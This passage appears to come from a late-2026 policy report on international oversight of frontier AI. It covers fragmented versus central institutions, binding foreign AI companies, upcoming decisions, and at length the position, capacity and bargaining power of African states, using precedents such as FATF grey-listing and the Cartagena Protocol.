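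The paper gives three advantages of this arrangement for AI. Governments can work on science, access and military uses at the same time instead of giving every task to one body. They can vary membership by subject, with universal membership for some and small coalitions for others. They can also begin with non-binding agreements, since treaties on many subjects will not be achievable for years.

It also identifies two drawbacks. Without anybody in charge, institutions may duplicate some tasks and neglect others, which makes it harder to hold governments to account. Dissatisfied states can also choose the forum that suits them or found a rival one. The paper cites cybersecurity as a warning, because discord among the major powers left its global governance badly fragmented. The paper's remedies are agreement on shared principles from the start and wide participation where possible.

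The UN's advisory body on AI made a strong counterargument six months later. It examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. In practice, choosing members separately for each subject had meant choosing the same rich countries. As a remedy, the advisory body proposed a small office in the UN secretariat to connect the separate efforts.

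Supporters of a single organisation can also argue that companies would face one set of tests and small states could follow one set of meetings. But Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp warned in 2020 that a central body can be slow and brittle, and that locking in a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation. The risk of locking in a bad design is high while the science of testing models changes every few months.

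Overlapping membership has become harder to sustain in 2026. Kazakhstan signed the September Call, joined Pax Silica in June and became a founding member of WAICO. WAICO's agreement allows this overlap, but Sytnik reports that the American government has drafted a warning that members of its alliance could lose their place if they also join the rival Chinese system. If the government acts on the warning, states will have to choose a bloc, and the flexibility that Carnegie valued will mostly disappear.

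Some functions need more centralisation than others. Readers can check several scientific reports against one another, and several funds can pay for computing. Warnings about dangerous models need more centralisation, because a regulator with only hours to act needs to know whom to call, and two bodies with different thresholds might disagree about whether there is an emergency. Governments could share one list of contact points and one method of measuring capabilities even if they kept everything else separate.

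### Whether outsiders' companies could be bound

A treaty binds the states that join it, and those states bind companies through their own laws. If neither the United States nor China joined an AI body, it would therefore have no legal authority over a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. Its members could still regulate what foreign developers do on their territory. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London, and American developers have offices and data centres in many other countries. A member could require any company with a local laboratory to report serious incidents, wherever they happened, and fine companies that failed to do so.

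The European Union tried to regulate much further beyond its borders when it planned to charge airlines, from 2012, for the emissions of whole flights to and from Europe, including the part over other countries. China forbade its airlines to comply without permission, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to comply. The EU suspended the charge for intercontinental flights that year and kept it for flights within Europe. Similarly, members of an AI body could probably enforce rules for models sold or built in their countries, but rules for training runs in America would risk Washington ordering American companies not to obey.

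Contracts are another way to bind companies. After a factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing brands signed an agreement with trade unions that provided for inspections and binding arbitration. The brands' home governments did not have to join. Unions later took two brands to arbitration, and one paid $2.3 million to settle. The ten AI companies that first signed the Paris Call could turn their promises on testing and early warning into similar contracts with an oversight body.

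Companies would sign only if they gained something, such as quicker approval in members' markets, and the developers most willing to cut corners would be the least likely to sign. An order from a company's own government would also override the contract. Britain's position shows the limits of access by consent. Burnham's office has told AI leaders that it expects "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, but it relies largely on American companies to agree to this.

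Chinese developers would be harder to reach by either method. They have fewer laboratories abroad, and many release models that anybody can download, so they would lose less if refused a market. An oversight body that included only middle powers could therefore learn a good deal about American models and have some influence over their release, while knowing much less about Chinese ones.

### Decisions ahead

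| Date | Event | What governments could settle |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | General Assembly informal meeting on responsible AI | How much support there is for negotiating a convention |
| December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami, with a fourth Trump-Xi meeting of the year expected | The next steps in the American-Chinese dialogue |
| 1 January 2027 | A new UN Secretary-General takes over | Whether the UN leadership keeps pressing for Guterres's framework |
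| 10 January 2027 | The American-Chinese trade truce expires | Whether talks on AI continue if the trade dispute resumes |
| May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York | Common understandings on priorities for governing AI |
| June 2027 | AI summit, Geneva | Red lines, if middle powers can agree on them by then |
| During 2027 | Britain's G20 presidency | The Manchester Compact |
| During 2027 | General Assembly review of the Scientific Panel | Whether the Panel continues, and on what terms |

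The dates of the Miami meeting and the trade truce come from The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of Guterres's successor is critical because he leaves several initiatives unfinished, including a Global Fund for AI. A Secretary-General cannot create an oversight body, but can put a proposal to every government and keep asking for an answer.

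The Assembly's informal meeting on 15 December is meant to build political support for the May Dialogue and, like other informal meetings, will not adopt a resolution. The number of governments that ask for negotiations there will show whether Singapore or another state could safely propose a resolution in 2027. Supporters would not need American consent, because a majority like the one that appointed the Scientific Panel could open the talks. The United States would be free to stay away, as the Soviet Union did from the Chicago conference.

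## African states and the oversight of frontier AI

Opening treaty talks on AI would take 97 votes in the General Assembly if every member voted, and African governments have 54. No frontier developer is African, so these governments would be helping to write rules for companies they cannot regulate at home. Their concerns also differ from those of the United States, China and the European Union.

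### Exposure, dependence and rules made elsewhere

Many African governments would struggle to notice an attack by a foreign model, let alone contain it. The November summit in Barbados was partly about risks growing faster than countries' capacity to deal with them, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* cites a count showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, the specialists who contain cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six. Most low-income countries are African, though Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa are in higher income groups.

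Many Africans bank by phone, which already gives criminals a large target. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) describes fraudsters in Ghana who use deepfakes to pose as a victim's relatives and ask for mobile money. It adds that AI coding tools can find flaws in poorly defended government websites.

African users also depend on foreign companies for models and much of their computing. The continent has about 18% of the world's people and an estimated 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, while the United States has nearly 45% of that capacity, according to Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?* African governments had no say when the American government cut off foreign users from two Anthropic models in June. Chinese suppliers bring other risks. Segun and colleagues mention a 2020 report that accused China of spying on the African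 Union's headquarters through Huawei cameras. The Chinese government denied the accusation.

The third grievance is about who writes the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council in September that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had not adequately helped to shape (The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*). Standards written elsewhere can miss local dangers, since a model could pass its safety tests in English but fail them in Hausa. Capital FM cites a 2025 study which found that AI models supported only 42 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages, and only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy consistently.

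A country without a frontier AI developer shares the risk of a race but has no chance of winning it. African states therefore have a strong interest in restraint, but the countries in the race lose nothing by ignoring them.

### Whether frontier risk should come first

An African finance minister might reasonably treat frontier AI as a low priority. Only 53% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa have electricity, and only 36% of Africans use the internet, according to Munga (2026) in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* Munga discusses five issues for the continent, with AI's risks last, after the gaps in computing and skills, finance, governance and useful applications. The International Monetary Fund said in July that AI could enlarge Sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4% over a decade in the right circumstances. A slowdown in frontier AI development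 might delay some of that growth. In the same month, President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa warned that countries that hesitated to adopt AI would fall behind, according to iAfrica's *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI*.

Much of the harm that African researchers document has little to do with the newest models. Inspecting frontier laboratories in California would not have prevented the cases that Segun and colleagues list: altered audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election, online hate speech during Ethiopia's Tigray war, and facial recognition cameras in Uganda. Ugandan police said the cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists feared that the government would use the cameras against its critics.

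However, weak infrastructure also gives African states more reason to fear a global disaster. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten Africans was fully vaccinated against Covid-19, while rich countries were already giving third doses. If someone used an AI model to design a new pathogen, African patients would probably wait just as long for a vaccine. Much of the preparation for such disasters also helps with more ordinary harms. A team that can contain a cyberattack by an AI agent can contain an ordinary one, and people who test a model's safeguards in Hausa can check whether it produces election lies as well as whether it helps users make weapons.

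The objection that African governments have more urgent priorities than superintelligence is strongest against the expensive tasks. A country with no frontier AI developer and no large data centre has little use for its own inspectors. But a contact point that receives warnings day and night needs only about five people to cover the 168 hours in a week, and a government that ranks electricity far above superintelligence can still want those warnings.

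### Where African governments stand

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the 2024 Seoul statement on severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Of these three, only Kenya was among the 20 countries that first signed the September 2026 Call. South Africa, which had not signed in Seoul, was the only other African country among them. African states therefore made up 10% of the first signatories, although they make up 28% of the UN's members. By the Barbados summit, 32 states had signed. Government.nl lists nine governments as signatories in Paris in November, and Sierra Leone is the only African state among them.

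Kenya has taken part in these talks the longest. Its government wants developing countries to be "co-authors, not mere rule-takers" of AI regulation, The Standard reports, and has pushed for investment in regional AI and cybersecurity skills. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, wants every country to have enough expertise to make meaningful choices about the systems its people use, though he does not think each must build a frontier model.

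South Africa has asked for more. Eight days before the Call, Ramaphosa proposed at a summit in New Delhi that the BRICS countries set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. He also wanted mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that increase with a model's capability, and investment in developing countries' own AI (SAnews, 2026, *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*). South Africa's UN ambassador, Mxolisi Sizo Nkosi, then asked for a General Assembly statement committing countries to develop a global framework (Molobela, 2026, *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*).

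Working through BRICS would give African governments more influence, since Egypt and Ethiopia are also members, but the group does not include the United States, where most frontier developers are based. South Africa's domestic record on AI policy also weakens its case. In April its government withdrew a draft national AI policy after the reference list turned out to contain invented academic citations. A new draft was due to reach the cabinet in November.

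Angola's president, João Lourenço, told the General Assembly in September that Africans must have a voice in strategic decisions, including those on AI. He emphasized access to the technology more than limits on it, asking for digital public infrastructure, stronger cybersecurity and a role for more countries in developing AI. Angola was not among the first signatories of the Call.

Rwanda was not among them either, but it has made the most practical offer. Its prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, said in New York that the country's National AI Agency was ready to host shared testing for the region. According to KT Press' *AI Governance Cannot Be Inclusive Without Countries That Do Not Build AI* (2026), he warned that "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial". He supports pacing frontier AI development but objects to a handful of companies and countries setting the pace for everyone.

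The African Union's position is older and more general. Its Continental AI Strategy of July 2024 has 15 areas of action, and the 11th covers technical standards for safety and security. In that area, the Union asks members to regulate advanced systems, and plans an annual safety conference and an expert group on peace and security. It has since appointed the experts. But member governments have to carry out the strategy, and only six had a national AI strategy when the Union adopted it. A mid-term review in 2027 would be a good occasion for African states to agree on what they want from an oversight institution.

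Africans already sit on several of the new bodies. The Scientific Panel's members include Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende of Uganda, Rita Orji of Nigeria and Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal. They serve as individuals, and Orji and Dieng work at universities in North America. Kenya is the only African member of the testing network. It was the only founding member to join without a dedicated safety institute.

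Several African policymakers sit on the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU launched in July with 40 members. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda is a co-chair, and the members include an African Union commissioner and the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo. Munga calls the African members the largest group of policymakers from any region. But the commission can only advise and persuade. Its predecessor, which dealt with broadband, issued more than 70 recommendations in 15 years and missed several of its main targets.

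### What the 2025 study measured

Segun and colleagues took their figures on African governments from the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries. The index's researchers looked for evidence on 19 subjects, including "safety, accuracy and reliability", and sorted it into government frameworks, government actions and the work of non-state groups.

Of the 41 African countries in the survey, 11 (26.8%) showed some activity on safety in at least one of these categories, and only Kenya had evidence in all three. Africa's average safety score was the lowest of any region.

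The figure is weak evidence of the ability to oversee frontier developers, because countries could qualify easily. The evidence for Kenya included a statement in its digital plan that a future AI strategy should make systems safe. A country could also qualify through the work of a non-state group, even if its government had done nothing. The survey left out 13 of Africa's 54 countries. The share for the whole continent would be 20% if none of them qualified and 44% if all of them did.

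The data are also old. Researchers collected them between November 2021 and November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. Since then, the African Union has adopted its strategy, and Nigeria has begun to draft an AI law. Six French-speaking West African countries adopted a shared governance framework, announced in July 2026 during the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The advocacy organisation Niyel led that effort, according to *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* (Whitehead, 2026).

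AI policy in Africa has advanced faster than the capacity to test AI systems. Nsengiyumva said in September that most states could not assess a frontier model and would not be able to for years. Segun and colleagues had found no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa and recommended one for the whole continent. They also proposed an approach based on human rights, public education about AI, an annual African Union forum, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. Rwanda's offer would supply part of the institute. A much larger plan, a $60 billion Africa AI Fund for computing and other infrastructure, had not started by July 2026.

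### Africa's weight under different rules

African governments' influence over an oversight body would depend heavily on how it counted votes. The last two rows of the table are hypothetical.

| Rule | Africa's share | What African states could do if they all agreed |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, simple majority | 54 of 193 votes (28%) | Pass a resolution with 43 more votes |
| General Assembly, two-thirds majority | 54 of 193 votes (28%) | Block a decision with 11 more votes |
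| IAEA Board of Governors | 5 or 6 of 35 seats (14–17%) | Tip a close vote |
| FATF | 1 of 38 member countries (3%) | Speak through South Africa |
| Votes by population | About 18% | Block a decision that needs more than 82% |
| Votes by data-centre capacity | About 0.6% | Almost nothing |

If all 193 members of the UN General Assembly vote, a two-thirds majority requires 129 votes. Blocking one requires 65, which is 11 more than the 54 African states have. But the Assembly counts only members that vote yes or no, so 54 African votes would be enough to block if at least 32 other members abstained or stayed away.

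Africa has four elected seats on the IAEA's board, can compete with two other regions for a fifth, and has another seat reserved for the continent's most advanced nuclear state. In 1977 the board gave that reserved seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which was more advanced but under apartheid.

Of the institutions considered here, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gives African states the smallest role. South Africa is its only African member, and other African countries take part through regional bodies that can attend and speak at its meetings. FATF still judges all of them, so it is the best guide to what certification could do to states that had little part in writing the standards.

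### What the grey list did to South Africa and Nigeria

On 24 February 2023, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) put South Africa and Nigeria on its grey list. Ten of the 23 jurisdictions on the list were then African. South Africa had to complete 22 actions and Nigeria 19. FATF removed both countries in October 2025, after 32 months.

South Africa had belonged to FATF since 2003, while Nigeria belonged only to the West African regional body. Membership did not keep South Africa from being listed or from waiting as long as Nigeria to be removed. South Africa had also joined 13 years after FATF wrote its first recommendations, though in time to take part in later revisions.

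Nobody has cleanly measured what the listing cost either country. Kida and Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country is listed, which would have meant about $30 billion for South Africa. The real loss was probably much smaller, because investors had expected the listing and the country's banks were already under strict supervision. Before the listing, the consultancy Intellidex had estimated that it could cost up to 3% of GDP, or about $12 billion. After the listing, the European Union added both countries to its own high-risk list, which required European banks to make extra checks on their customers.

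The pressure brought reforms that South African politicians had put off. Years of corruption had weakened the country's investigators and prosecutors. Parliament changed several laws, and the authorities pursued more complex money-laundering cases. A defender of certification could fairly say that the list worked.

The balance could be worse for AI. An African state that failed its review might lose access to chips and models it cannot make itself, and the standard might require things the state does not need. The competent regulator in the earlier example cost $50 million a year, which is about 0.01% of South Africa's GDP but more than 0.3% of Rwanda's, and Rwanda has no frontier developer for the regulator to examine.

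FATF has partly corrected the same fault. Under criteria it adopted in 2024, the least developed countries normally face the process that leads to listing only if they pose a significant risk, and they get more time to improve. An AI body could make similar allowances from the start by tying a country's duties to the computing capacity it hosts. A state with few chips would keep records of chip imports and staff a contact point. Once a company planned a large data centre there, the state would need to have or borrow a regulator able to examine training runs. Without this added duty, developers could move to wherever the duties were lightest.

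### Votes, minerals, markets and legitimacy

Africa's 54 governments often do not vote as a bloc on divisive questions. When the General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine in March 2022, 28 African states voted in favour, one voted against, 17 abstained and eight did not vote. African members of the IAEA's board also split in 2006 over whether to report Iran to the Security Council. Egypt and Ghana voted in favour, while Algeria, Libya and South Africa abstained. African governments are already dividing over AI in a similar way, with Kenya backing the Nordic Call and Togo a founding member of China's WAICO.

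Minerals give African states limited leverage over frontier AI developers. Kenya's president, William Ruto, told the UN General Assembly in 2024 that Africa holds critical resources for the technology industry but gets little of the benefit. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about 70% of the world's cobalt, and the price more than doubled after it suspended exports in 2025, but cobalt is used mainly in batteries. Tantalum, which Congo and Rwanda both export, matters more for servers, but each server contains so little that doubling the price of tantalum would barely change the server's cost. Only a substantial cut in supply would hurt developers, and it would affect foreign refiners, many of them Chinese, before any American developer. Few other African countries could attempt such a cut.

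African countries with large markets have had some success against technology companies. In 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine on Meta. The company had warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country, but it stayed. That year Kenya's High Court also ordered Worldcoin, a company Sam Altman helped to found, to delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans. Both cases concerned products the companies already offered locally.

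African governments would find it harder to delay a frontier model. If they demanded tests before release, a developer could release the model elsewhere first, as in the earlier example of a coalition of middle powers, and it would probably have much less revenue at stake in Africa than in those countries. African governments would have more effect inside a larger coalition like the one LaForge and Orr propose, whose proposed members include South Africa.

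Richer countries cannot make an oversight institution legitimate on their own. If most African governments opposed an institution that claimed to protect everyone at risk, that claim would be hard to defend. China's offer of training places suggests that Beijing values their support. African governments can use that support to bargain, but they will have much less bargaining power once the founders have settled the rules.

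The 2000 Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms is the most encouraging precedent. Few African countries had a biotechnology industry, but African negotiators came with a common position and a draft text. An Ethiopian scientist, Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, spoke for most of the developing world in negotiations against the United States, Canada and other grain exporters. Under the final text, exporters need the importing country's consent before they first ship living modified organisms, such as seeds, for release into the environment. The importing country may refuse even if the science is uncertain.

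Under the Cartagena Protocol, exporters won lighter rules for genetically modified grain meant for food or animal feed. The United States never joined, but American companies still have to respect a member country's decision when they sell modified seed there. A similar consent rule for AI could require developers to give a government their test results before selling a new model to hospitals or ministries. It would work poorly for models that people download, because downloads don't go through customs. Governments would also need staff who could interpret the test results.

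The Treaty of Pelindaba, which bans nuclear weapons from Africa, began with a complaint much like the present one. France tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert in 1960, and African leaders declared in 1964 that they wanted the continent free of nuclear weapons. The treaty opened for signature only in 1996, after South Africa had dismantled its own bombs, and came into force in 2009. In a protocol, outside nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons against members or test them in Africa. Britain, China, France and Russia have ratified the protocol, while the United States has signed but not ratified it.

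African states could offer a similar exchange on AI. They would refuse to host unlicensed training runs or let smuggled chips pass through, and the frontier states would promise to warn them of incidents. Africa has only 0.6% of the world's data-centre capacity, so it would give up little and could expect little in return today. Its commitment would be worth more if developers began to look for sites with lighter rules. The treaty took 45 years to enter into force after the declaration, which is also a reason not to wait for full agreement.

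### Seats, mandates and testing centres

A new oversight body could reserve seats for Africa, as the IAEA does. On a board of 35, Africa would have about ten seats if they were allocated by share of UN membership and six if by share of population. Choosing which states fill them would be harder. Seats reserved for the most technically advanced states would usually go to countries such as South Africa, Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria, leaving out the low-income states with the weakest defences. With six seats, the African Union could give one to each of its five regions, to rotate among that region's members, and keep the sixth for the strongest technical candidate.

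Governments would hold all these seats, and some use AI against their own citizens. Independent groups can partly offset this. In October, six Africans from journalism, technology and related fields formed a council to give public advice on AI policy, according to Capital FM, though it will not act as a regulator. An oversight body could let such groups submit evidence directly.

A common African Union mandate would help small delegations that cannot follow every meeting. The Union has had a permanent seat in the G20 since 2023, so it could speak for the continent when Britain presents the Manchester Compact. South Africa's place in the G20 is less secure, since Trump said in 2025 that he would not invite it to the Miami summit. The Union's reach is also limited because it has suspended several members after coups, including Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, whose governments still vote at the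 UN.

A mandate can also be too rigid. In 2005 the African Union demanded two permanent seats on the Security Council with the same veto as the existing permanent members. Its leaders then rejected a compromise with Brazil, Germany, India and Japan that would have postponed the veto, and Africa still has no permanent seat. On AI, the Union would do better to agree on a minimum, such as incident warnings and access to test results, and leave each government free to ask for more.

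Regional evaluation centres would let several countries share scarce specialists. Rwanda has a government agency ready to host one, but some neighbours would not trust it. UN experts have accused Rwanda of backing rebels in eastern Congo, which Rwanda denies, so Congolese ministries might not send a centre there details of their weak points. Several linked centres would avoid this problem and could cover more languages. They could grow out of the UN's network for AI capacity-building, which has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

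African centres could start with language tests, which take relatively few resources. Singapore's joint exercise used about 600 prompts per language, so covering 25 African languages on that scale would take 15,000 prompts. If two people each spent three minutes judging every answer, this would take 1,500 hours, or a little less than one person's working year, not counting translation. Tests for dangerous skills in hacking or biology require far more computing and security, so African centres would do better at first to send staff to the institutes that run them.

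Few African centres could store a frontier model safely, but they could test one without having a copy. A centre could write its own questions and have the developer, or the developer's national institute, run them and return the answers. The developer would see the questions and might train on them, so the centre would need new ones for each test.

The Paris signatories recognised that the testing network could make results more accessible to countries in different regions, but they did not say how. Warnings should go to every country's contact point at once, whether or not the country has a centre. Detailed results could go to centres that can keep them secret. Other countries could receive a summary before release of the languages tested and the failure rate in each, so that a government could at least see when its people's languages had not been tested.

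African testers who find a fault in a model also need protection. After South African scientists reported the omicron variant, other countries banned flights from South Africa. An oversight body could forbid its members from restricting trade with a country for reporting a problem in a model developed elsewhere.

All of this needs steady funding more than large sums. A centre with the same $15 million annual budget as the main American testing centre would cost the 54 countries an average of about $280,000 each a year, and the planned Africa AI Fund is 4,000 times the size of that budget. But African governments have been slow to pay for joint bodies. In 2016 the African Union's members agreed to fund the Union with a 0.2% levy on imports, but fewer than half have applied the levy, and foreign donors still pay for much of the Union's budget.

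Donors could also pay for the centres, but a government or AI company that supplied the money could withdraw it after an unwelcome result. Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity-building, though he leaves office at the end of December, as the UN News Service reported. Compulsory contributions from the members of an oversight body would be safer, with the states whose companies build the models paying the largest shares.
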